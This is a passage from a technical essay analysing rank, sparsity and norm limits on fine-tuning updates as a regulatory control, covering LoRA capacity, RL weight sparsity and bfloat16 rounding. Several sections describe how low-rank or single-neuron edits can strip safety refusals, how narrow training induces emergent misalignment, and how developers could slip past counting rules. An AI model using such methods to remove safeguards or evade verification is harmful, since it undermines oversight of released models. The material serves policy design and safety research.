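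LoRA also learned less in these experiments. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and the best LoRA model, at rank 256, solved 22.4%. After training on a much smaller set of programming questions and answers, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning at about 50%, while ranks 16 and 64 scored lower. Biderman and colleagues warned that the high-rank updates don't prove that the tasks need high rank, because full fine-tuning may not find a low-rank solution even where one exists.

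Thinking Machines later tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models, searching for the best learning rate separately in each case. On two large sets of worked examples, high-rank LoRA improved at the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. They kept learning, but more slowly, so the rank did not set a firm limit on what they could learn.

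By a rough calculation, a rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 2.75 million weights, could memorise 5.5 million tokens of text, or around forty novels. This uses figures from Thinking Machines, who cite earlier research in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight, and put the information in typical training text at about 1 bit per token. At the same rates, memorising the 20 billion tokens of Python would take a rank of more than 3,000. The storage figure comes from artificial data and very long training, so practical capacity is probably lower. A model can also learn from text without memorising it. Still, it seems that a rank-one limit could stop an adapter from storing a large library, but not a single dangerous manual.

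Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from how they are scored, needs far less capacity. Thinking Machines found that rank-one LoRA matched full fine-tuning when it used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems. A supervised example provides information in every token, whereas an attempt scored only as right or wrong provides at most one bit. With about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, the run could supply at most about 320,000 bits, roughly a ninth of the number of trainable values in the adapter. Thinking Machines predicted that a low-rank update could also reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned long step-by-step reasoning through reinforcement learning over 5.3 million attempts.

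### Thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went well below the size of a rank-one adapter. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses

W* = W0 + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V contain the two strongest singular directions of the base matrix and their strengths. Each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training sets only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many matrices can share. An update of 13 such numbers takes up 26 bytes. The update to each matrix has a rank of at most two, but it generally changes every weight in that matrix.

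Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised training with the same number of parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%. Morris and colleagues argue that in supervised training the model has to learn every detail of the example answers, relevant or not, while the reward in reinforcement learning singles out what matters for success.

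The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain, because a second comparison in the paper uses a starting score of 88.2%, measured by other researchers. From that score, the improvement is less than four points. The same comparison includes harder tests, which left more room for improvement. These runs all used reinforcement learning on the same Qwen model.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | Average of six mathematics tests, including GSM8K |
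|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

Training thirteen parameters gave Qwen about two thirds of the average improvement from full fine-tuning. Thirteen parameters cannot store much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Morris and colleagues suggest that training mainly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Qwen may also have seen similar problems during its original training, and Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters to do equally well. All the tests are in mathematics. Even so, a rank limit of 2 permits this update, and a regulator could hardly set a much tighter limit without banning LoRA.

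### Does a lower rank keep a model closer to the original?

On average, limiting the rank of an update seems to preserve more of a model's existing abilities than full fine-tuning does. In the programming experiments of Biderman and colleagues, the fully fine-tuned model's average score on three tests of common sense and science fell to 41%, against 51% for a rank-64 model. In the mathematics experiments, the advantage almost disappeared at rank 256.

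In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) measured the change in the model's answers more directly, using the KL divergence. This compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text and is zero when those probabilities are identical. They trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion weights on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, at ranks from 4 to 128. The divergence from the original model grew with rank and was about ten times as high at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below. Accuracy hardly depended on rank. In a separate comparison on Gemma, full fine-tuning diverged at least ten times as much as rank-16 LoRA.

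The accompanying theory gives an upper limit on the divergence, and this limit increases with rank, but it applies only to a single layer and a given number and size of training steps. The experiments ran for just 300 steps, with one run for each setting, and used the same learning rate throughout. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate for full fine-tuning, so some of the gap between the two methods may come from LoRA training more slowly. The scaling factor γ could also affect the comparison between ranks. If γ is inversely proportional to the rank, the expected first step is the same size at every rank, but if γ is fixed, the step grows with the rank.

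So low rank tends to go with small changes under ordinary training, but it doesn't enforce them.

### Safety training at rank one

Training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tried to avoid this by limiting the rank of the update. They trained three open reasoning models of 7, 8 and 14 billion weights on harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but weakened their reasoning. Rank-one LoRA on the feedforward layers made them about as safe, and their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the originals. Scores fell slightly in a few cases, such as programming for the 14-billion-weight model, and the smallest model improved.

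Higher ranks gave no better trade-off between safety and reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a simplified linear model, in which refusing takes only a few directions and any extra directions available to the update can disturb what the language model already knows. The damage grows with the number of extra directions but shrinks when the existing ability is spread over many dimensions, as reasoning appears to be. The benefit of limiting the rank disappeared when they gave the same training to an instruction-tuned model without special reasoning ability, which agrees with their theory but limits how widely the result applies in practice.

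Reversing a rank-one update takes another rank-one update of the same size, so an update policy whose limit lets a developer add refusals this way also permits their removal. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) found in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* that a rank-one edit can weaken refusals even in a model with 320 billion weights.

### Broad misalignment at low rank

A low rank can make the side effects of training worse. One such side effect is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model express hostile or harmful views on unrelated subjects. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) studied how it depends on rank in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, then asked it eight questions unrelated to code. Another model judged 800 answers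 from each version. The share that were both coherent and misaligned was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. With full fine-tuning on the same data, it was 0.3% over four runs.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to teach the model a separate skill of writing insecure code, so training makes an easier change and strengthens a malicious persona already in the model, which would write bad code anyway. An update with more capacity could teach the narrow skill and leave the persona alone. The rank-one update made the model more dangerous than full fine-tuning did, even though full fine-tuning moved the model's internal vectors about 1.75 times as far.

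The trend across ranks is less certain than it looks from the figures. It comes from one run at each rank, and when Drake and Eberstadt repeated the rank-32 training, one of five runs showed no effect. The higher-rank models had also learned the training examples more thoroughly, so the models differed in more than rank. Models of 7 and 14 billion weights showed no peak at low ranks.

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, had proposed much the same explanation, but expected misalignment to peak at an intermediate rank, because a model fine-tuned at very low rank would learn too little to cause harm. He tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs each, on a version of the 32-billion model specialised for code, and found a peak around rank 50. But the misalignment rates were only about 2%, most of the effect came from two questions, and some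 misalignment remained at high ranks. The two studies disagree about which rank is worst, and neither found the steady fall in misalignment at lower ranks that a regulator would hope for from a tighter limit.

Fine-tuning without a rank limit can also cause misalignment. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, the training data mattered more than the rank. Full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice, instead of insecure code, made the same model give misaligned answers about 22% of the time.

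### What a rank bound excludes

A rank bound is much better at preventing the replacement of a matrix. Suppose a developer wants to replace a 4096 × 4096 matrix of random weights with an unrelated one, both with a typical weight of 0.02. The difference between the two matrices is spread over all 4096 directions. The best rank-8 update would remove less than 1% of the squared Frobenius norm of that difference, so nearly all of the old matrix would remain. Trained matrices have more structure than random ones, but an unrelated model would still differ from the base model in far more than eight directions per matrix. The bound has to cover the total change, since a series of low-rank updates can add up to a high-rank one.

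A low limit on rank also rules out learning large amounts of new information, because the update can't store the contents of billions of tokens. This makes it hard to turn a general model into an expert on a large private archive, for example. Teaching the model a modest number of facts, a style or a new way of using its existing knowledge is much easier.

A rank bound also rejects harmless updates, including most kinds of rounding and some updates that change very few weights. A company that wanted to train all the weights on its own customer-service records would have to use LoRA instead or truncate the update to the allowed rank.

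### Stable rank

Ordinary rank counts every direction equally, however weak, whereas stable rank weights each one by the square of its strength relative to the strongest. Stable rank is close to 1 for an update with one strong direction and 4,000 negligible ones, and a little noise hardly changes it. It is therefore attractive for a policy meant to tolerate rounding errors.

In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that full safety training produced updates with a stable rank of around 40 to 100 in most layers. In an update with a stable rank of 40, no direction can account for more than 1/40 of the squared norm, so the eight strongest account for at most 20%. Yet rank-one training made the model about as safe as full training did. Most of the change full fine-tuning made to the weights was apparently unnecessary for refusing, and the stable rank of a finished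 update is a poor guide to how much change the task required.

A limit on stable rank has a serious flaw because making an update larger can bring it under the limit. A limit of 10 would reject the random-sign update, whose stable rank is 1024. Adding a rank-one update of norm 0.155 raises the spectral norm so much that the stable rank falls to about 8. The combined update would pass, although it contains all of the rejected one.

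A rule could instead cap the norm of what remains after removing the update's eight strongest directions. This rule would tolerate small rounding errors. Strengthening one direction would not help an update pass, because removing that direction would still leave nearly all of the random-sign update.

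## What does a limit on the number of changed weights allow?

A sparsity bound rules out training that slightly changes most of a model's weights, as ordinary supervised fine-tuning does. It allows changes of any size to a few weights. How strict the bound is depends mainly on who chooses which weights can change, and the number that count as changed depends on how precisely the model stores them.

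### Named weights or any weights

A policy can name the weights that may change, or it can limit the number of changed weights to k and let the fine-tuner choose which ones. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) leaves the choice to the fine-tuner, and its proofs hide the positions of the changed weights from the verifier. Such a policy can still freeze a whole block by setting that block's k to zero, but in any other block the fine-tuner may change any of the weights, up to its limit.

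Naming the weights can give an exact guarantee. A model's embedding is a table with one row of numbers for each token, the word or word fragment that it reads as a unit, and the model looks up only the rows for the tokens in its input. Suppose a policy permits changes only to the rows of 20 reserved tokens. The fine-tuner can write anything into those rows, and the model will still treat every text without a reserved token exactly as before. (This holds if the model has a separate matrix for scoring the next word. GPT-2 uses the same table for both jobs, so there a changed row also affects what the model writes.)

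In a model of width 4096, those 20 rows hold 81,920 weights. A limit of 81,920 changed weights guarantees very little if the fine-tuner can choose which weights to change. Llama-style models of this width have 8,192 normalisation weights in each layer, which scale everything that enters the layer's attention and feedforward parts. The fine-tuner could switch off ten of the 32 layers by setting their normalisation weights to zero, which would change about 0.001% of the weights in an 8-billion-weight model.

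Choosing which weights to change helps the fine-tuner even when the weights play similar roles. A small change to a weight alters the model's score on a task in proportion to the gradient for that weight, so the fine-tuner can compute the gradients and change the weights with the largest ones. If the gradients in a 4096 × 4096 matrix followed a bell curve, the 200 largest would average about 4.6 times the typical size, and a more uneven distribution would raise that ratio. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) found that single neurons can control whether a model refuses, so even a very small k does not ensure that refusals will survive.

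How much a model can learn also depends on which weights are allowed to change. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model of 1.5 billion weights with reinforcement learning while freezing part of it. They ranked the weights by their size in a low-rank approximation of each matrix and called the top half "principal". Training only the principal half gave the worst progress of all the selections they tried. When they trained the other half and the smallest weights, together about 70% of the total, the model's progress closely matched that of full training and it reached similar accuracy.

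Neither version of the bound limits how much a permitted weight can change. In a 4096-wide matrix with a typical weight of 0.02 and inputs of typical size 1, each output is typically about 1.3 in size. Raising a single weight to 20 would change one of those outputs by about 20. The only limit is the largest number the storage format can hold, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in the most common formats.

### Reinforcement learning changes a minority of weights

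Reinforcement learning can leave most of a model's weights unchanged even when no rule limits how many may change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten published models before and after reinforcement learning. The models covered seven algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, which use scores of the model's own attempts, and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were the same afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given answers, only 6% to 15% stayed the same. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were the same after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

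A similar proportion of weights changed in nearly every layer and matrix, except for the normalisation weights, which hardly changed. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports fewer changes from reinforcement learning than from supervised training, but finds most of them in the middle layers.

In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues measured rank, these sparse updates had an average rank of 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. A sparse update can have high rank, since the diagonal update reaches full rank by changing one weight in 4096. A typical reinforcement-learning update could therefore satisfy a generous sparsity bound but exceed any rank bound of the size used for LoRA, even though Thinking Machines found that rank-one LoRA can learn as much from the same kind of training.

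Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that updates are sparse mainly when the training text resembles what the model would already produce, so reinforcement learning itself may not be the cause of the sparsity. When they did supervised training on correct answers that the model had written, 91% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged.

They then tested whether training only the changed weights was enough to match full training. They went back to the starting model, froze every weight that full training had left unchanged, and repeated the training with the same data and settings. The resulting models did at least as well on these tests as the fully trained ones. With DPO, the average score on five tests was 41.9%, against 40.3% after full training. With PRIME, an algorithm that also rewards individual reasoning steps, the score on a set of mathematics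 problems was 72.2%, against 69.8%.

Mukherjee and colleagues offer weaker evidence for their further claim that the retrained model was nearly identical to the fully trained one. With PRIME, 90.5% of the weights in the two models agreed to within 0.00001, but this includes the frozen weights, which agree automatically. If they made up 77% of the total, as in the published PRIME model, about two in five of the trained weights differed by more than that. All the weights agreed to within 0.0001, but this is a loose test. At the learning rate used, a weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far, so many weights in the untrained model might also be that close to their fully trained values.

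A policy that names the weights that may change has another problem, because this selection came from a complete training run and another run changes a somewhat different set. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights changed in one had also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. A list taken from one run would therefore forbid about 40% of the changes in the next, although training might compensate by adjusting the permitted weights.

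### What 16-bit storage hides

Most developers store language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. Near 0.02, the spacing is about 0.00012, so a weight of that size has to move by at least 0.00006, half the spacing, before its stored value changes. Smaller weights have finer spacing, so the smallest change that alters the stored value is always between about 0.2% and 0.4% of the weight.

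Rounding can turn a dense, low-rank update into a sparse, nearly full-rank change in the stored weights. Suppose a matrix is stored in bfloat16, its weights follow a bell curve with a typical size of 0.02, and an update adds 0.00001 to every weight. After rounding, only the weights smaller than about 0.004 in magnitude change, which is about 15% of the total. Because these weights are scattered across the matrix, the rank of the update rises from 1 to nearly the full 4096.

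*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured this effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights during reinforcement learning. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. The training algorithm, Adam, typically moves a weight by about the learning rate, which was 0.000003. At that rate, a weight of 0.02 needs about 20 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changes. The software adds up these small movements in a 32-bit master copy of the weights, so a change may appear in the bfloat16 value many steps later.

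The number of changed weights depends heavily on the numerical format. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights in a 30-billion-weight Qwen model were unchanged after a step of reinforcement learning. In FP16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing than bfloat16, 97.6% were unchanged. The share was higher in bfloat16 and highest in an 8-bit format.

### How much of the sparsity is rounding?

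Those figures are for single steps, whereas a policy would limit how many weights differ between the start and end of training. Zhu and colleagues counted the changes over whole training runs, treating a weight as unchanged only if its bfloat16 value was identical. Reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6% and 18.8%. In one case, developers had applied the two methods separately to the same 14-billion-weight model and reached similar performance in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning left 18.8% of that model's weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning left 68.3%.

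The difference between the methods is real, but Zhu and colleagues dispute the explanation. Mukherjee and colleagues thought that training never touched most of the unchanged weights. Zhu and colleagues argue that training moves these weights too, but by less, and that rounding hides the movement. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite work by Shenfeld and others in which storing the weights in 32 bits removed most of the sparsity but did not improve performance.

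They don't think rounding alone explains why weights stay unchanged, because steady movement would build up in the master copy and eventually change the stored value. A rough calculation supports this. Over 1,000 updates of 0.000001 each, a weight that always moves the same way travels 0.001, which is easily enough to change the stored value of a weight of 0.02. A weight that moves up and down at random ends up only about 0.00003 from where it started, and its stored value doesn't change. Whether a weight counts as changed therefore depends on both the number format and how consistently training pushes the weight in one direction.

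That consistency seems to come from the base model. Zhu and colleagues found that the changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict across five runs with different data and algorithms. They then rewrote some layers of another model, changing the weights but not the function the layers computed. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the rewritten layers but stayed high in the others. A list of permitted weights therefore applies to only one way of writing the model, and a developer who reorders its neurons would need a new list.

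### What a counting rule has to specify

A rule that counts changed weights has to specify the number format and when two values count as equal. Mukherjee and colleagues treated weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged. In their appendix, a tolerance a thousand times smaller reduced the unchanged share from 96.0% to 71.8% in one model and from 80.8% to 52.5% in another, but left it at about 68% in a third. Comparing the stored values bit by bit avoids the problem.

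Both models' weights also have to be in the same number format. If the approved model has 32-bit weights and the fine-tuned one has bfloat16 weights, rounding alone changes nearly every weight, since only about one 32-bit value in 65,536 is also a bfloat16 value. A regulator could round the approved model the same way before comparing them, but the rounded version would then be the base model, and rounding can affect safety.

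Choosing the level of the cap is just as difficult. Mukherjee and colleagues' figures suggest that a cap of 30% would allow almost all reinforcement learning, but only four of Zhu and colleagues' twelve reinforcement-learning models would pass under their stricter count. The model that changed most, at 64%, came from a series of very long training runs. The cap would separate models largely by learning rate, length of training and type of data, none of which shows whether the resulting model is safe.

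Developers can also reduce the count by training at a lower learning rate, or by restoring the old value of every weight that moved only slightly during training. Neither is necessarily an evasion, since a model released with the old values really does have fewer changes, and rounding to bfloat16 already discards small movements without obvious harm to performance. But undoing the small changes leaves the large ones in place, so the main effect of the training may remain even though the count is lower.

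A limit set as a share of the weights can allow far more changes than a small fixed k. Changing 20% of an 8-billion-weight model means changing 1.6 billion weights. In their GPT-2 experiment, Shang and colleagues allowed 200 changes in an embedding table of about 38.6 million weights.

### Numbers trained, changed and added

The number of values that a developer trains can differ greatly from the number of existing weights that change. For example, the 13-number update that improved Qwen's mathematics generally changes every weight in the matrices it applies to. Other methods leave the existing weights unchanged and add new numbers beside them. The table compares some cases for a model of width 4096, where the LoRA update and the reinforcement learning apply to one square matrix.

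| Change | Numbers trained | Existing weights changed | Numbers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 selected weights | 200 | up to 200 | 0 |
| Rank-8 LoRA, merged into the matrix | 65,536 | nearly all 16.8 million, before rounding | 0 |
| Rank-8 LoRA, kept in a separate file | 65,536 | 0 | 65,536 |
| 20 prefix vectors | 81,920 | 0 | 81,920 |
| Reinforcement learning on all weights | 16.8 million | about 8% to 64%, in bfloat16 | 0 |

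A LoRA update gives the same outputs, apart from rounding, whether it is merged into the existing weights or kept in a separate file. If only changes to existing weights count toward the limit, the separate file passes any sparsity bound, even k = 0, while the merged matrix fails almost all of them. Developers could therefore avoid the limit by not merging.

### Prefix tuning

Shang and colleagues give prefix tuning, which adds trained vectors before the user's text, as the prime example of sparse change. Twenty vectors of width 4096 contain 81,920 values. Giving each of 32 layers its own 20 vectors would bring the total to about 2.6 million.

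For prefix tuning, one version of the paper recommends setting k to the number of prefix tokens multiplied by the embedding width, which is 81,920 here. But the prefix changes no existing weights, so it would satisfy the limit even with k = 0. Prefix tuning doesn't need the larger k, which allows up to 81,920 of the block's existing weights to change.

The other version gives k = 200 for GPT-2's embedding, which doesn't fit the recommendation either. GPT-2 has a width of 768, so 200 changes can't rewrite even one token's row, and a 20-vector prefix would hold 15,360 values. The paper also uses k in places for the number of rows that may change. If k means rows here, k = 200 would permit 153,600 changed values, so a policy has to state the unit along with the number.

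There are several ways to count additions, each with a drawback. One is to treat every added number as a weight that was zero in the base model. This works for a separate LoRA file, because a LoRA update made of zeros has no effect. It doesn't quite work for a prefix, because a prefix of zeros already changes the model's output. Attention divides a fixed total among all the available positions, and even a vector of zeros receives part of that total.

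Another way is to count each added number towards k. A separate rank-8 LoRA file would then use 65,536 of the allowance, while the same update would use nearly 16.8 million after merging. To avoid this discrepancy, the policy could require developers to merge whatever can be merged before counting, and set a separate cap for the rest, such as prefixes. The policy would also have to cover everything the developer loads with the model, because a prefix can sit in its own file or in the software that runs the model, and comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning would not reveal it.

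### What a sparsity bound excludes and admits

The bound is good at excluding retraining that changes weights throughout the model. In every case that Zhu and colleagues counted, supervised fine-tuning of the whole model changed at least 81% of the weights, which would exceed even a 50% cap. Substituting an unrelated model would also exceed it, as would most merged LoRA updates, unless rounding erased enough of the changes. To stay under a tight cap, a developer would have to train only a small selection of weights or discard most of the changes after training.

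A very small k also limits how much new information an update can carry. For 200 weights in GPT-2's embedding, each new bfloat16 value holds 16 bits and the choice of position adds about 19 more. The total is roughly 7,000 bits, or 875 bytes, about the length of a long paragraph. Choosing the 200 weights in advance would cut this by more than half. Even a small percentage of a large model's weights can carry far more. One per cent of an 8-billion-weight model is 80 million weights, nearly 30 times as many numbers as in the rank-one adapter that could, by a rough estimate, memorise around forty novels.

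A limit on the number of changed weights allows any edit that needs only a few of them, however large the changes. Some of these edits are useful, such as giving a new token its meaning or adjusting a model's bias terms. But the limit also allows edits that disable whole layers through their normalisation weights or make one connection a thousand times stronger. Specifying which weights may change can keep such edits away from sensitive parts of the model, if someone knows which parts those are, but limiting the size of the changes also requires a norm bound.

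## How can the limits be combined, across a model and over time?

A policy can set a different limit for each part of a model, or several limits for the same part. Rules that cover several parts jointly, such as a limit on the total change across the model, are harder to express. Successive releases are the most difficult case, because a model can stay within the limits at every release and still end up far from the approved version. The policy can prevent this by comparing each release with the approved version.

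### A limit for each block

Shang and Chen build a policy block by block. Each block gets one of the three basic classes or an intersection of them, meaning that the update must satisfy every class in the intersection. The whole policy is the product of the block classes:

F = F1 × F2 × … × FL

An update complies if its part in block 1 belongs to F1, its part in block 2 belongs to F2, and so on for all L blocks.

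For GPT-2, Shang and colleagues limit the rank of changes to the attention matrices and the norm of changes to the feedforward matrices, and they freeze all but 200 weights of the token embedding. In each of the 12 layers, the updates to the query, key, value and output matrices of attention and to the two feedforward matrices must satisfy

rank(ΔQ), rank(ΔK), rank(ΔV), rank(ΔO) ≤ 8

‖Δ1‖F, ‖Δ2‖F ≤ 3.0

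and the update to the embedding must satisfy

number of nonzero entries in ΔE ≤ 200

A feedforward matrix in GPT-2 has 2.36 million weights, so the norm limit lets a typical weight move by about 0.002.

| Update | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-8 LoRA on the attention matrices | passes | within the rank limit |
| The same update, a thousand times larger | passes | attention has no norm limit |
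| Rank-16 update to one attention matrix, however small | fails | rank above 8 |
| 0.001 added to every feedforward weight | passes | norm of 1.54 in each matrix |
| New embedding row for one token | fails | 768 changed weights |
| Rounding every weight to bfloat16 | fails | attention rank and embedding count |

Adding a norm limit to the attention blocks would stop the oversized LoRA update.

The result also depends on how the weights are divided into blocks. OpenAI's code for GPT-2 stores the query, key and value matrices of a layer side by side as one 768 × 2304 matrix. A rank limit of 8 on each of the three allows the joined matrix to change by up to rank 24. A policy also needs a rule for blocks it does not name. The GPT-2 policy omits the position embeddings, which have 786,432 weights, and the biases in the attention and feedforward parts. Freezing unnamed blocks by default would be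 safest.

### Rules that connect blocks

Shang and Chen describe two further kinds of policy as compositions of the basic classes. A block-sparse policy lets at most s blocks change:

number of blocks with Δ(i) ≠ 0 ≤ s

A group-norm policy either caps the norm of each block's update or caps the sum of those norms:

‖Δ(i)‖F ≤ εi for every block i

‖Δ(1)‖F + … + ‖Δ(L)‖F ≤ B

Separate caps form a product, but the other two rules do not. Under a product, a fine-tuner can combine the attention changes from one compliant update with the feedforward changes from another, and the result will always comply because no block's limit depends on what happens in another block. The intersection of two products is also a product, so every policy built from block classes by taking products and intersections has this property.

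Under a block-sparse policy, two updates can each comply while a mixture that takes some blocks from one and the rest from the other does not. If s = 1, an update to block 1 alone complies, and so does an update to block 2 alone, but a mixture that includes both changes breaks the limit. The same can happen under a shared budget. If one update uses all of B on block 1 and another uses all of B on block 2, a mixture that includes both changes exceeds B.

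A block-sparse policy is a union of ordinary product policies, one for each choice of blocks that may change. With 16 blocks and s = 4, there are 1,820 choices, each with 12 blocks frozen and four free. *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* (Eldar and Mishali, 2008) studies the same structure in signal processing, where the problem is to reconstruct a signal from a few measurements. If a signal can draw on any k of m known subspaces, there are "m choose k" possible combinations, and their union is not itself a subspace. A fine-tuner who is willing to reveal which four blocks changed could name them, and the verifier could check the product policy for that choice.

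A limit of k changed weights across the whole model does not achieve the same thing. Suppose that the 16 blocks are 4096 × 4096 matrices and the policy should let any four of them change freely. Then k must be about 67 million, but that would also let the fine-tuner change a quarter of the weights in every block. To guarantee that no more than four blocks change, k would have to be 4, which allows only four changed weights in the entire model. If the policy specifies which four blocks may change, it can set a limit of zero for each of the other twelve.

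### Dividing a norm budget

Separate norm caps on each block can allow a large total update. Squared Frobenius norms add across blocks, so 16 blocks with a cap of 1 each can together move by √16 = 4. Keeping the total within 1 using equal caps requires a cap of 0.25 per block. That cap would also rule out an update of norm 1 confined to a single block, even though its total norm is within the limit.

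A shared budget avoids this problem, but the two obvious versions treat concentrated changes differently. The table shows how far each changed block can move when they all move equally.

| Changed blocks | Cap of 1 per block | Total Frobenius norm ≤ 4 | Sum of block norms ≤ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Shang and Chen's language could express the limit on the total Frobenius norm if it also allowed the whole model to count as one block, but it still could not express the limit on the sum of the blocks' norms. On a plot of one block's norm against another's, the region allowed by the sum limit is a triangle, while separate caps give a rectangle and a total Frobenius limit gives a quarter disc. No finite number of rectangles and quarter discs intersect in a triangle.

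Theory gives some support for capping the sum. The bound that Neyshabur and colleagues proved for a whole network grows with the sum of the layers' relative spectral changes, so capping that sum would directly control the bound, though it is too loose for transformers to matter much. Eldar and Mishali minimise a sum of block norms to find signals that use few blocks. A cap on the sum only discourages the use of many blocks, so a fine-tuner can still change all 16 slightly.

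### Low rank and small norm together

Requiring an update to meet several limits at once can rule out updates that a single limit would allow. Of the four example updates of equal Frobenius norm, only the single-entry update meets both a rank bound of 8 and a sparsity bound of 5000. Neither bound limits how large that entry can be, so the policy also needs a norm bound.

The intersection of a rank bound and a norm bound has a training method of its own, the norm-bounded LoRA (NB-LoRA) of Wang and colleagues. It writes the update as

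Δ = 2BᵀSA

where A and B have r rows each and S is a diagonal matrix of caps s1 ≥ s2 ≥ … ≥ sr. Training adjusts two unrestricted matrices, and a formula called the Cayley transform converts them into A and B in such a way that AAᵀ + BBᵀ is always the identity matrix.

At rank one, this means A and B are vectors whose squared lengths add up to 1. The product of their lengths is then at most 1/2, so the update's only singular value, 2s1‖A‖‖B‖, is at most s1. Wang and colleagues prove that at higher ranks, the first singular value is at most s1, the second at most s2, and so on. Setting all of these caps to ε gives a spectral bound of ε. For a Frobenius bound, the caps can vary during training as long as their squares add up to ε².

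The NB-LoRA paper also proves that the unrestricted matrices can be set to produce any update within the caps. An earlier method, DeLoRA, also guarantees a Frobenius bound, but it can produce only some of the updates that the bound permits. With a limit of 10, its updates had a norm of only about 2.5, and NB-LoRA was about 10% more accurate under the same limit.

The results on forgetting come from a vision transformer that recognised about 80% of the images in ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Wang and colleagues adapted it to read house numbers. Standard LoRA and two of its variants learned the new task well, but their accuracy on ImageNet fell below 10%. NB-LoRA learned the new task about as well and kept most of the accuracy on ImageNet. Stopping the other methods early would not have helped, because they lost the old ability before they had finished learning the new task.

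Loosening the norm limit raised accuracy on house numbers but lowered it on ImageNet. The comparison with other methods probably makes NB-LoRA look somewhat better than it is, since the results for most of those methods depended heavily on settings such as the learning rate.

The limits in this experiment were also looser than they sound. They applied to the update's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, and the tightest was 10% of the original matrix's nuclear norm. A random matrix of this model's width, 768, has a nuclear norm about 326 times its largest singular value, so a 10% limit would let an update concentrated in a single direction be about 33 times as strong as the matrix's strongest direction. The ratio is lower for trained matrices, whose singular values are less even, but a regulator who chose 10% of the nuclear norm as a cautious limit could still allow much stronger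 updates than intended.

For language models, Wang and colleagues tested accuracy and stability but not forgetting. On a Llama model with 70 billion weights, ordinary LoRA failed to train at the highest learning rate, while NB-LoRA scored 83.3% on school mathematics. At lower rates, the two did about equally well. NB-LoRA took about 9% longer to train.

### A safety edit that is sparse and low-rank

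An update can be useful even when several limits together leave it little room. Chat models often refuse harmful requests in English but answer them in languages with less training data. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, tried to close this gap without further training. They found "safety neurons", feedforward units that respond very differently to harmful and harmless requests, and edited only the matrix columns that feed them.

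The edit brings these neurons' activations on harmful requests in other languages close to their activations on the same requests in English. Subject to a rank limit, Liang and colleagues minimise the remaining difference plus two penalties, one for any effect on harmless requests and one for the edit's squared Frobenius norm. The best edit has an exact formula, so they can compute it in one pass. It satisfies the rank limit and changes only the selected columns, but the penalty does not guarantee a bound on its norm.

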